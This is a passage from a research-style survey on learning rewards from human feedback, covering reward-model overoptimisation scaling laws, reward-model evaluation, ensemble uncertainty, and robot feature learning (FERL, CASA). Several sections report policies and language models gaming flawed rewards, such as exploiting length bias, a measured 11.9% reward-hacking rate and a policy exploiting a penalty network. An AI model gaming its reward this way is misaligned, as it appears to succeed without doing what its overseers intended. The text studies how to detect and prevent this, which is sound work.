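where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. The first term describes the early gains and the second the growing damage. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β, and then falls, even as the small model's own score keeps rising. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the peak comes at d = 5 and is worth 2.5. Halving β doubles both numbers.

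Larger reward models had a smaller β, so developers could optimise against them for longer before the gold score fell. More comparisons also helped, but only if they were new. Training four times on the same comparisons left the gold score unchanged, while training once on four times as many improved it substantially. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and the larger ones needed almost as many comparisons as the smaller ones to improve on that.

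Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the training data. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to score length highly, and optimisation then produces answers so long that the rule no longer holds. The spinning arm is the same kind of failure, with speed in place of length. They also point out that human labels may not match what people want, a source of error their experiment leaves out because the gold model's labels are correct by definition.

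Training a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar rise and fall, and finds that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in quality is at most

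σ√(2·min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. The reason is that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the learner knows nothing about the rest. The best of m draws from a bell curve lies only about σ√(2·ln m) above the average, and this grows very slowly with m. Setting p = 1 for simplicity and allowing plenty of optimisation, 600 comparisons give a ceiling of 3.8 standard deviations and 300,000 give 5.2. Five hundred times as much data raises the ceiling by 37%.

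Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons for reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As predicted, the best achievable gold score grew roughly as the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, although plain ln M fitted almost as well for the smallest model. They conclude that the allowed divergence should grow with ln M, since a faster increase risks over-optimisation. The formula describes more data of the same kind. It also treats the qualities of different answers as unrelated, so it leaves out what a reward model could gain by learning a general rule from one set of answers and applying it to others.

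### Which errors shrink with scale

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested larger models and more data together. They trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, with users' votes as the preferences. The effect of scale depended on the kind of error.

Reward models of every size made steadily fewer mistakes with more training data when judging answers with planted factual errors, or well-written answers that missed the question. On questions with a checkable answer, in mathematics, coding and science, model size mattered most. As training data grew, the smallest model didn't improve on any of these tests, the middle one improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, and the largest improved on all of them. More data brought no improvement at any size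 on tests of subjective preference, such as which of two chatbot answers people liked better.

The bias towards long answers shows how scale can remove a false correlation. In most of the forum pairs, the answer with more votes was also the longer one. Early in training, the model ranked 82% of these pairs correctly but only 57% of the pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer. With more data, its accuracy rose slowly on the pairs where the shorter answer won and stayed about the same on the others. The training data contained enough popular short answers to show that people were not voting for length. In Feeding, by contrast, hardly any recorded path went behind the head, so the network had almost no exceptions to learn from.

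Wang and colleagues suspect that scores on the subjective tests didn't improve partly because some tests rewarded style. After they corrected for length and formatting, the largest model mostly beat the middle one, but more training data still didn't help. Some people also want a short answer where others want a thorough one, and a model that gives each answer a single score can't match both preferences, however large it is.

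The source of the data can matter as much as the size of the model. Wang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 preference pairs from each of three sites. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, it scored 84.4 with StackExchange data, 77.0 with Reddit and 69.0 with Quora. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a collection of 40 million pairs, of which people and language models together selected 26 million. A 1.7-billion-parameter reward model trained on this collection beat the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model on average across seven benchmarks.

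A much larger model also doesn't automatically handle varied preferences better. *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models generalise across diverse preferences. In that test, a general language model with 235 billion parameters, prompted to act as a judge, ranked 69.77% of pairs correctly, while a purpose-built reward model with 8 billion parameters ranked 69.97% correctly. This comparison can't isolate the effect of size, because the two models also differ in how they produce scores and what they trained on.

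### When the more accurate model is the worse teacher

Most of these results measure accuracy on a fixed set of pairs, the kind of test that the reward models of Tien and colleagues passed. How well such tests predict the behaviour of the resulting language models has varied. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse language models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test built from new human-written prompts. Models scored about 20 points lower on it, but their scores corresponded closely to performance in use, so a better test can make accuracy somewhat more predictive of behaviour.

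Accuracy is not enough to judge a reward model, because it measures only which answer in a pair scores higher, not by how much. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training take arbitrarily long. If the answers a language model currently writes all score between 0.500 and 0.501, the differences are so small that training barely changes the model, even if the order is right.

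*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that the more accurate reward models usually gave worse results when used for training. The reward models were language models that judged which of two stories was better. "Thinking" judges wrote out their reasoning first, while "Answer-Only" judges gave the verdict immediately. A gold judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes on stories, supplied the labels for smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion. At every size, the Thinking judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of stories. But when the smaller judges were used to train a story-writing model, the Answer-Only judges led to higher peak quality, as rated by the gold judge, in seven of eight matched settings.

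With judges of 4 billion parameters, the story-writer trained with the Answer-Only judge peaked at 961 on a chess-style rating scale. The one trained with the Thinking judge peaked at 803 and then dropped to 501. Training had raised the Thinking judge's accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%, but an untrained version of the same judge had produced a story-writer rated 542 by the same point. Making the Answer-Only judge larger helped, even when it was already larger than the model it was training.

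Raychev and colleagues caution that the two kinds of judge also differ in how they learned, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. The gold judge is an Answer-Only model, so it could favour small judges of the same type, and a limited check with a different judge was inconclusive. The experiment shows that choosing a reward model by its accuracy on fixed pairs can lead to the wrong choice, but it doesn't show which kind of judge people would find better.

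Scale doesn't repair a badly designed reward. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied model size and reward design, and one flawed design still misdirected training at 32 billion parameters. With a better design, the largest model still had a reward-hacking rate of 11.9%, meaning it sometimes raised its score without doing what the reward was supposed to measure.

### What size repairs and what needs different data

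A larger model helps when a preference depends on something a small one can't work out, such as whether a proof is correct. It can also make better use of exceptions in the data, such as the short answers that forum users preferred. If the data contain no exceptions, a larger model can't make up for their absence. For example, a learner of any size needs comparisons in which the spoon goes past the mouth to distinguish −x from −|x|.

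The case for varied data is strong in principle, but the robot experiments only partly support it. In a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues added comparisons involving the current policy's own paths and updated the reward 50 times, yet performance stayed poor. They also tried penalising the policy for straying from the recorded situations. This made the results worse, because the policy could now also exploit errors in the network that measured how far it had strayed.

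More data of the same kind did work in a fourth task, in which a simulated robot runs forward. With 780 pairs, the learned reward scored a poor policy above a good one. With 7,140 pairs it scored the two about equally, and with 52,326 it scored the good one clearly higher. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the true reward being simple. It depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received directly as an input.

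In Itch Scratching, by contrast, the network received all the measurements it needed to detect a scratch, which requires contact near the itch, movement since the last contact and limited force. It still failed, even with more data, a larger network, perfect labels and no irrelevant inputs. Performance improved sharply only when the researchers added an input that recorded whether the robot had just scratched the itch.

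## Can a learner tell that none of its hypotheses fits?

In the Itch Scratching task, the researchers knew the true reward, so they could see that the learned one had failed and look for an input to add. A robot in someone's kitchen has only that person's pushes and demonstrations to learn from. Bobu and colleagues argue that the robot can still use these to detect when its whole space of objectives is wrong. A push that no hypothesis explains well is a sign that the person cares about something the hypotheses leave out.

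### Estimating the fit along with the weights

The standard method fixes β, the number that sets how closely a person's choices follow reward, before learning starts. Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with the weights. Their learner keeps a probability for every combination of weights w and confidence β, and updates it after each input:

new P(w, β) = P(input | w, β) × old P(w, β) / (sum of this product over all combinations)

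This changes the earlier example of the woman who pushes the arm away from her body, where one push made the learner 99% sure of the table hypothesis. Keep the same likelihoods for the usual β, and suppose she could have made 100 different pushes. At β = 0, each push then has a probability of 0.01 whatever she wants:

| Hypothesis | Likelihood at β = 0 | Likelihood at the usual β |
|---|---|---|
| Low over the table | 0.01 | 0.002 |
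| Far from the laptop | 0.01 | 0.00002 |

If all four combinations start out equally probable, the learner gets each one's probability by dividing its likelihood by the sum of all four, 0.02202. The table hypothesis then has a probability of 0.012 / 0.02202, or 54%, and β = 0 has 0.02 / 0.02202, or 91%. A second push of the same kind changes these to 51% and 98%. The learner stays undecided between its hypotheses but becomes nearly certain that neither explains her. If the space also contained the correct hypothesis, with a likelihood of 0.4 at the usual β, one push would give that hypothesis a probability of 95% and β = 0 a probability of 7%.

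Bobu and colleagues flag a misfit when the most probable β is below a threshold for every setting of the weights. What the robot should do next depends on its job. If it shares a task with a person, it can stop and ask what she meant. If it only receives occasional corrections, it can ignore the one it can't explain. It can also plan with the updated probabilities. If all the probability is on β = 0, the correction leaves these probabilities, and therefore the plan, unchanged.

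β is meaningful only if the weights have a fixed length. In the Boltzmann formula, β and the weights appear only as a product, so weights of (1, 0) with β = 2 predict the same choices as weights of (2, 0) with β = 1. If the weights could be any length, the learner could make β arbitrarily small or large without changing its predictions. Bobu and colleagues give every weight vector length one, so that a low β can only mean that choices follow the reward loosely.

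### Wasted effort in a push

Updating every combination of weights and β takes too long while a person is holding the arm. In 2018, Bobu and colleagues derived a faster estimate for corrections, which assumes that people don't push harder than they need to. Let u be the push and u\* the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. If the robot knows only about height and the woman pushes straight down, u and u\* are the same. If she pushes mostly sideways and the arm dips a little, u\* is only a light downward tap, so most of her effort went into something the robot doesn't measure.

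Among all the pushes with the same effect on the known features, the Boltzmann model makes gentler ones more probable, at a rate set by β. After an approximation to the sum over possible pushes, the log-likelihood of β is

−β(|u|² − |u\*|²) + (k/2)·ln β + constant

where |u|² is the squared effort and k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push. Setting the derivative to zero gives the most likely value:

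β = k / (2(|u|² − |u\*|²))

Suppose k = 3 and a push has a squared effort of 4. If 3.5 would have been enough, β = 3 / (2 × 0.5) = 3. If 1 would have been enough, β = 3 / (2 × 3) = 0.5.

These numbers have no absolute meaning, so the robot has to learn what counts as low. Bobu and colleagues recorded pushes from people who had been told what to correct, and fitted one distribution of β to pushes about features the robot knew and another to pushes about features it lacked. From a new push, the robot can then compute p, the probability that the person meant a known feature. The update to the weights becomes

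new w = old w + α·p·(Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path))

In the earlier arithmetic, a push that lowered the arm reduced the weight on height by 0.2. If p is 0.1, the reduction is only 0.02.

### What the experiments found

The tests with demonstrations used the same three features as before (efficiency, table and laptop) and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. Twelve people guided the arm while it held a cup. When Bobu and colleagues asked them to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β and the correct weights. Combining all 12 still gave the correct weights, but β fell from around 100 for a good single demonstration to about 1, because two people came too close to the laptop. When the participants were asked to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, the probability spread almost evenly over the weights and concentrated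 on the lowest values of β.

For corrections, Bobu and colleagues reused the recorded pushes of 12 other people, varying which features the robot knew about. On average, β was significantly higher when the robot knew the feature that the person meant to correct (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). The many β estimates behind this test are far from independent, because they come from only 12 people and the analysis counted the same pushes under several feature lists. β was close to zero for pushes about missing features but ranged widely for pushes about known ones, so a clumsy push about a known feature could look like a push about a missing one.

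A user study then tested whether the estimate improves learning. Twelve people corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. The robot knew the relevant feature in only half the tasks. Each person worked with a robot that estimated β and with one that treated every push as meaningful. The main measure, regret, was the difference in features between the path the robot took and the path it should have taken. When the feature was missing, regret was significantly lower with the estimated β (p = 0.001). When the robot knew the feature, the two methods had very close average regret and didn't differ significantly (p = 0.9991), though this doesn't prove that they are equally good. Participants also reported less unintended learning (p = 0.0046), but they didn't rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

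This is good evidence that a robot can avoid some harm from a missing feature. But the robot learned what a low β looks like from pushes about a cup's height and angle, and the study tested it on the same kinds of push. The calibration also required people whose intentions the researchers already knew. A household robot would need the calibration to carry over to wishes that nobody had thought to include.

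### When β misleads

A known feature can hide a missing one if the two change together. In a test from another starting position, people kept the cup away from their bodies. Some of their paths also stayed clear of the laptop, and these gave a high β for the laptop hypothesis, so the robot would not have detected the missing feature. Other people took a short path that ignored the laptop, which gave a low β. With all 12 demonstrations combined, the robot's confidence was lower than in the test where people were avoiding the laptop, so the detector worked, but only because some people happened to take paths that separated the two features.

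Poor teaching can also look like a missing feature. Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep a cup close to the table, which the robot could measure. The robot added up the cup's distance from the table along the whole path, so the best demonstration dropped straight to the tabletop and then slid along it. Most people instead lowered the cup gradually, as they normally would when putting one down. A single such demonstration left the robot unsure what the person wanted, but all 12 demonstrations together led it to the right weights with a reasonably high β.

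Low confidence can also come from a wrong model of how people choose. The formula for corrections assumes that pushing is equally tiring in every direction. Someone sitting beside the robot may be unable to reach over the arm, so she pushes it from the side even though she wants it lower. Her push looks wasteful under the formula, so β is low even though height is one of the robot's features. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a wrong model of the person from a wrong space of objectives. This matters because adding features would not fix the robot's assumptions about her reach.

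### Why gaps are harder to detect in a richer space

Bobu and colleagues say that perhaps the biggest limitation is that a richer hypothesis space makes it harder to detect when none of the hypotheses fits. With more hypotheses, a wrong one is more likely to explain any single input well. The robot then treats whatever that hypothesis leaves unexplained as ordinary noise and doesn't detect a problem.

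In the formula for β, the push u\* has to match the effect of u on every known feature. Once the robot has as many independent features as there are directions to push in, only u itself matches, at least for small pushes. The denominator is then zero, so β is infinite no matter what the person wanted. The obedience test by Milli and colleagues has a similar weakness, since enough features can make any order the best choice.

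Bobu and colleagues avoid this extreme by estimating β separately for each feature. But each new feature adds another chance of a coincidental fit. For example, if a push in three dimensions has a squared effort of 4, and β of 3 or more counts as a good fit, a feature has to account for at least 3.5 of the 4. An irrelevant feature that changes fastest in a random direction will line up with the push this well about 6.5% of the time. The chance that at least one such feature fits is 49% with ten features (1 − 0.935¹⁰) and 87% with thirty.

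More inputs help because a wrong hypothesis must explain all of them. Suppose each wrong reward function has a one in ten chance of explaining each input, independently of the other inputs. The chance that at least one of N wrong functions explains all m inputs is at most N × 0.1ᵐ. Four inputs bring this below 1% for the robot's 19 weightings, and 12 inputs bring it down to 1% for a space of 10¹⁰ reward functions. The number of inputs needed grows only with the logarithm of N, as it did for estimation error.

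This calculation's weak point is that it assumes independence. If demonstrations that stay clear of the laptop always stay clear of the person too, a hundred of them are no better than one. Bobu and colleagues therefore ask for inputs that are diverse as well as numerous, but leave open how a robot should get them.

### Disagreement between reward models

Reward models for language models are among the richest classes in use, so most of them can fit almost any set of comparisons. Standard training also gives no equivalent of β, because it absorbs β into the scale of the scores and returns a single number for each answer. Even a poor fit is hard to interpret, because human annotators typically agree with one another only 60–75% of the time. If a reward model gets 70% of new comparisons right, it may be missing something important, or people may disagree about the answers.

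*From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of how researchers measure uncertainty in language models, distinguishes reward models that estimate the ambiguity in the human data from those that estimate the model's own uncertainty. The most common way to estimate the model's uncertainty is to train several reward models, known as an ensemble, and see where their scores differ. Widely differing scores for an answer suggest that the human comparisons didn't settle how to score it.

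In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested whether disagreement among reward models can be used to prevent the fall in quality that Gao and colleagues measured. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people, but in some experiments they flipped 25% of its labels to imitate human disagreement. They trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples. They then optimised a language model against the five models' average score, their lowest score, or their average minus a multiple of the variance.

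Suppose four models give an answer 2 points and the fifth gives it −3, while all five give a second answer 0.8. The choice of rule decides which answer wins:

| Rule | Disputed answer | Agreed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Lowest score | −3.0 | 0.8 |
| Average − 0.5 × variance | −1.0 | 0.8 |

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with a single reward model. With noisy labels, optimising the average still led to over-optimisation, but the two cautious rules avoided it. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation without eliminating it. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the original language model eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, preventing over-optimisation required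 a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that all three rules are versions of one formula. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training a language model against a reward model.) The formula replaces the score r with

−c · ln(average of exp(−r/c))

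where c sets how much weight goes to the more pessimistic members of the ensemble. For the disputed answer above, c = 10 gives 0.78, c = 1 gives −1.42 and c = 0.1 gives −2.84. As c grows the result approaches the average, and as it shrinks the result approaches the lowest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula equals the average minus the variance divided by 2c.

This tells developers what each rule assumes, but it can't make the disagreement informative. Hahami and colleagues stress that the variance is useful only if it tracks how uncertain the reward is. Five models are also too few to measure the variance well, since a variance estimated from five draws has a typical relative error of √(2/4), or about 71%.

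### Errors that every model shares

Ensembles looked less effective in experiments with human labels. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then made five reward models from each, giving 25 per task and size. The 25 were about equally accurate on new comparisons from the same source as the training data, but they disagreed on answers chosen by optimisation. When two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time.

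Reward models that shared pretraining disagreed less and tended to overrate the same answers. Coste and colleagues built their ensembles from such models. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, a larger reward model compared the answers each method picked with those of the original language model. It scored the picked answers higher 85.3% of the time for an average single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining, and 90% for one with separate pretraining.

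Some errors remained even when the ensemble's members were pretrained separately. After training against the ensemble, about half of a chat assistant's answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the human data, where people preferred lists no more often than they rejected them. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. On a third task, a reward for factual accuracy led to short summaries with few numbers, since summaries with little information contain few mistakes. In each case, the ensemble's members mostly rewarded the same habit, so the amount of disagreement between them did not reveal the error.

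Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to how ensembles behave far from their training data. Disagreement is a good guide on close calls, where small differences between models change the verdict. Further from the data, the models may all extend the same pattern in the same way. In the Feeding task, five networks trained on paths that approached from the front would probably all learn to reward a smaller x, and so give high scores to a spoon behind the head. The comparisons don't determine the correct score there, but nothing in the training makes the networks give different scores.

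Disagreement therefore shows where the data allow models in the class to differ, which is not what situational confidence measures. It doesn't show whether the class contains the right reward, because five models that lack the same information can be wrong in the same way. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because it tends to bring the models closer together whether or not they are right.

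### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods estimate uncertainty in other ways, but none is clearly better. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared two kinds of ensemble with two other methods. One of these switches off random parts of a single network and measures how much its scores vary. The other puts a probability distribution over the weights of the final layer. A good method had to report low uncertainty when it ranked a pair correctly and high uncertainty when it didn't. The best method depended on the data set, the model's size and its earlier training. Starting from a model already tuned as a reward model often mattered more than the choice of method.

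Larger models brought diminishing returns in this test, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. That fits the conflict between richness and detection but is weak evidence for it, because smaller models were also slightly overconfident when they were certain. The comparison used fixed pairs of answers and didn't train a language model with any of the methods. As with accuracy, a good result on fixed pairs may not carry over to the answers that optimisation produces.

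*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) tests its method in training. It uses conformal prediction, which sets the width of an uncertainty range from the errors a model made on held-out data. Uncertain rewards then have less influence on the language model. The paper reports less reward hacking on three data sets. But the usual guarantee for conformal prediction assumes that new cases resemble the held-out ones, and optimisation makes this less likely to hold because it pushes the language model towards unusual answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) also reduces uncertain rewards, but its measure of uncertainty includes ambiguity in people's preferences as well as the model's own uncertainty.

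Another approach is to measure how unusual an answer is, which could catch an error that every reward model shares. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) looks for outliers in a reward model's internal representation of answers using the Mahalanobis distance, which is how far a point lies from the centre of the data relative to how much the data vary in that direction. If joint speeds in the recorded paths had a standard deviation of 2, an arm spinning 200 units above the average would be 100 standard deviations out, even if five reward models gave it a high score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a similar idea to best-of-n sampling by subtracting a learned penalty that is meant to be larger for less typical answers.

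Penalising unusual answers also penalises unusually good ones. And a policy can optimise for the measure of distance itself, as happened when Tien and colleagues penalised one for leaving the recorded situations.

Distance also can't reveal a missing feature in a familiar situation. When the woman pushes the arm away from her body, the arm may be in an ordinary position on an ordinary path, so a detector of unusual behaviour wouldn't flag it. Five reward models with no information about where she is would probably also give the result similar scores. A low β can flag her push because β depends on how well the robot's hypotheses predict what she did, but it doesn't show which feature is missing.

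## How can the space be enlarged from human input, and does it help?

A low β suggests that the woman's push was about something the kitchen robot doesn't measure. The robot can ignore the push or stop and ask what she meant, but without a new feature it will misread her next push in the same way. Some of the same researchers built a robot that enlarges the space, the year after they set that idea aside. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) describes the method, FERL, in which an unexplained push prompts the robot to ask for data about what is missing but doesn't itself define the new feature.

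### Teaching one feature at a time

When a person pushes the arm, FERL estimates β. If β is above a threshold, the robot updates its weights as usual. Otherwise, it asks for several feature traces. To give a trace, the person moves the arm from where the missing feature is strong to where it is weak. To teach "close to my body", the woman would start with the cup right in front of her chest and move it away until she felt comfortable, then repeat this in other directions and at other heights.

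Traces work because people are bad at putting numbers on a feature but can easily order positions by how much of it they have. A trace of 31 recorded positions shows which position in any pair has more of the feature, so it gives 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 ordered pairs, and ten such traces give 4,650.

The robot uses these pairs to train a small neural network φ, which takes the raw positions of the arm's joints and nearby objects and returns the feature's value. The Bradley-Terry formula, with the feature in place of the reward, gives the probability P that the first position in a pair has more of the feature than the second.

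The loss for each ordered pair is −ln P, so the network learns to give the earlier position the higher value. This loss alone would let one trace run from 9 down to 6 and another from 3 down to 0, even if both started at the woman's chest. A second loss therefore compares the starting points of different traces, and likewise their end points. This loss is −ln P − ln(1 − P) for each pair, which is lowest at P = 0.5, where the two positions have equal values. If a trace has to start where the feature is only half as strong, the person can indicate this with a percentage.

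The robot then adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero and goes back to the push it couldn't explain. It changes only the weight of the feature that the push altered most. In the earlier example, the push lowered the height along the path from 10 to 8, and the robot wrongly reduced the weight on height by 0.2. Suppose the same push lowers closeness to the woman's body from 12 to 5. With the same step size of 0.1, closeness gets a weight of 0.1 × (5 − 12) = −0.7, the weight on height doesn't change, and the planner looks for a path further from her.

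FERL keeps every old feature and weight, and learns the new feature from data the person gives for that purpose. The procedure in the 2020 objection instead recomputes the best space from human data. Recent data still have a lot of influence on the new weight in FERL, because a single push sets its size.

### The test against starting rich

Bobu and colleagues first tested whether a robot arm with seven joints could learn the right features from traces given by an expert, someone familiar with the algorithm. They compared six learned features with the true ones at 10,000 positions across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. Four traces were enough to learn height above the table and distance from a laptop. A feature that penalised passing above or between two objects needed more, and with ten traces the network learned only its general shape.

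Learning a feature from raw measurements can fail in the same way as learning a whole reward from them. In the 2022 journal version of the work, Bobu and colleagues describe a network whose input was 97 numbers, including every joint's position, angle and orientation. The network often learned coincidental correlations among these numbers. They cut the input to 36 numbers and still had to train each feature on positions alone or orientation alone.

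The main experiment compared FERL with a richer model fixed from the start, a neural network that learned a reward from demonstrations by deep inverse reinforcement learning. The network received the raw positions as well as the features the robot already knew. In each of three tasks, the true reward gave equal weight to two features, one of which the robot lacked. The missing feature was distance from the laptop in one task, height above the table in another and distance from a person in the third. The robot also knew the angle of the cup, which had a true weight of zero, so a good learner had to ignore it.

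FERL received up to ten traces, and the network received the same number of full demonstrations, which the expert chose to be as informative as possible. The network had more data points, because a demonstration contained 61 positions on average and a trace only 31 (journal version) or 39 (conference version).

FERL's reward was closer to the true one at every amount of data (F(1,595) = 335.5, p < 0.0001). Its error fell steadily with more traces, while the network's error showed no such trend. Paths planned with FERL's reward also scored better on the true reward (F(1,596) = 15.0, p = 0.0001). The network's results varied much more with the demonstrations it received (F(1,4) = 12.1, p = 0.025). Bobu and colleagues conclude that the network probably overfitted to its demonstrations, and add that more data might solve the problem. In this test, the class that grew did better with less data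 than the class that was rich from the start.

The evidence is weaker than the large F value suggests. The value comes from about 600 rewards trained on repeated draws from small pools of expert traces and demonstrations. The result therefore doesn't depend on a lucky draw, but it might not hold for other teachers.

The comparison also changed two things at once, since FERL had both a growing feature list and feature traces, which the network never received. A trace isolates one aspect of the task and covers positions that a good demonstration avoids, such as the space right above the laptop. The main comparison didn't include a network trained on both traces and demonstrations, which would have shown how much of FERL's advantage came from the data alone. The true reward also suited FERL, since it was a weighted sum of a few features.

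### Simple rewards and novice teachers

In the journal version, Bobu and colleagues also tested robots that start with no features. With FERL, the person teaches each feature with up to ten traces, then gives one to three demonstrations to show how the features combine. When the reward depended only on height above the table, the network eventually learned it well from up to ten demonstrations, and its paths were as good as FERL's. With two or three features, it did worse than FERL, even with 20 or 30 demonstrations.

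Across the three tasks, FERL's reward error was lower overall (F(1,535) = 148.8), but the quality of the planned paths didn't differ significantly. The difference in path quality was significant when the researchers excluded the simple task. That is weaker evidence, because they chose to exclude it after seeing the first result.

Twelve people who were new to FERL then taught it three features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. Their features were far better than those of an untrained network and not significantly worse than the expert's (p = 0.096). When the robot lacked only one feature, a reward that used the novices' version of it beat the deep network (F(1,62) = 41.2), even though the network had learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm.

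When the robot built the whole reward from the novices' features, this advantage disappeared. With only one feature missing, the robot still had an accurate version of the other relevant feature, but now every feature was noisy. Expansion can therefore fill one gap even when the teaching is imperfect, but errors may build up when a robot learns many features this way. The comparison favored the network, since all of its data came from an expert using the physical arm, while novices had taught FERL's features in a simulator.

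These participants all had a technical background, and the researchers told them which features to teach. A person at home has to work out which feature is missing. The woman who pushes the arm away knows that she wants more distance, but someone who finds the robot's movements uncomfortable may not know how to trace a path between "less comfortable" and "more comfortable". Bobu and colleagues say that a feature such as comfort may be too abstract to teach, and that strict limits are awkward to show with a gradual trace.

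FERL also has no test for rejecting a badly taught feature. Bobu and colleagues suggest checking whether the enlarged feature list explains the person's input, or showing her what the robot has learned and letting her decide whether to keep it. The experiments all came from one research group. They also kept the true reward fixed, so they don't show whether a taught feature still helps explain the same person's pushes days later.

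### Adding a whole objective

Sometimes a person wants a robot to do an entirely different task. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) studies robot arms that a person drives with a keyboard or joystick while the robot guesses the goal and helps to reach it. The robot has a list of possible objectives, each with its own cost function. For a goal location, the cost function can be the arm's distance from it, added up along the path. For a skill such as pouring, the cost function can be a neural network.

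If the person wants something that isn't on the list, standard methods can push the arm towards the wrong goal with great confidence. Suppose the robot knows a green goal and a purple one, and the person steers towards a red goal that it doesn't know. For each known goal, the robot computes the excess cost of her path:

excess = cost so far + cost of the best way to finish − cost of the best path from the start

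The probability of her path under each goal is roughly proportional to exp(−β × excess), and the standard method sets β to 1. Dividing each probability by the sum over the known goals gives the beliefs. Her path is a poor way to reach either goal, but it is slightly worse for purple, and this difference grows with every step.

Confidence-Aware Shared Autonomy (CASA), the method of Zurek and colleagues, estimates β for each goal instead:

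β = tk / (2 × excess)

where t is the number of time steps and k is the number of dimensions in each of the robot's actions. Dividing the excess by time matters because even a person heading for a known goal makes more mistakes over a longer path. With k = 3, the two measures might develop like this:

| | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Excess cost for green | 20 | 40 |
| Excess cost for purple | 26 | 52 |
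| Belief in green, with β = 1 | 99.8% | 99.999% |
| Estimated β for green | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The belief approaches 1 because it depends on the growing gap between the two goals, whereas β stays low because it depends on how badly green explains each step. When Zurek and colleagues simulated a perfect path to an unknown goal, the belief in one known goal soon reached 1, which would have left the person with no control. CASA sets her share of control at 1/β, capped at 100%, so she gets 25% when β is 4 and all of it when β is 0.75.

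If β is below a threshold for every objective, CASA prompts the user for demonstrations. It learns a new cost function from them by deep inverse reinforcement learning and adds it to the list of objectives, leaving the old ones unchanged.

Eleven people tested CASA on a simulated arm. Some tasks had a known goal, and others required moving to an unknown goal or pouring from a cup, which the robot hadn't learned to do. On the unfamiliar tasks, before any learning, CASA led to fewer key presses (p = 0.0005) and smaller errors (p = 0.005) than a standard method that helps more as the arm nears the predicted goal. The standard method pulled the arm towards another goal because the intended path passed close to it. CASA did about as well as no assistance, as it was designed to do when it can't help.

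Participants then gave five demonstrations of each unfamiliar task and tried again. For the new goal, CASA now required fewer key presses than no assistance but didn't improve accuracy or smoothness. For pouring, which is harder to do by keyboard, it reduced effort and wasted motion. Participants rated the robot's understanding and help much higher after it had learned from the demonstrations.

This is a small test on later human input, in which only the same people drove the arm again, on the same two tasks, after the robot had learned from them. They didn't repeat the task with the known goal afterwards, so the study doesn't show whether a longer list makes the robot more likely to mistake an old objective for a new one. Zurek and colleagues also warn that a very clumsy driver heading for a known goal might seem to want something new.

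Five demonstrations were enough for CASA, although the deep network in the FERL experiments struggled with ten. This is probably because CASA only had to help with tasks people had just demonstrated, while the FERL experiments tested the network across the arm's whole reach.

### Features suggested by a language model

FERL and CASA depend on a person to show what is missing. A language model can propose missing features with less effort from the person. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024) contrasts a demonstration with a worse path and uses a verbal description of the difference to suggest which features the current reward leaves out. The robot then relearns the reward with those features, and the process repeats as needed. If the woman's demonstration curves around her head and the robot's path passes under her chin, "distance from the face" would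 be an obvious candidate.

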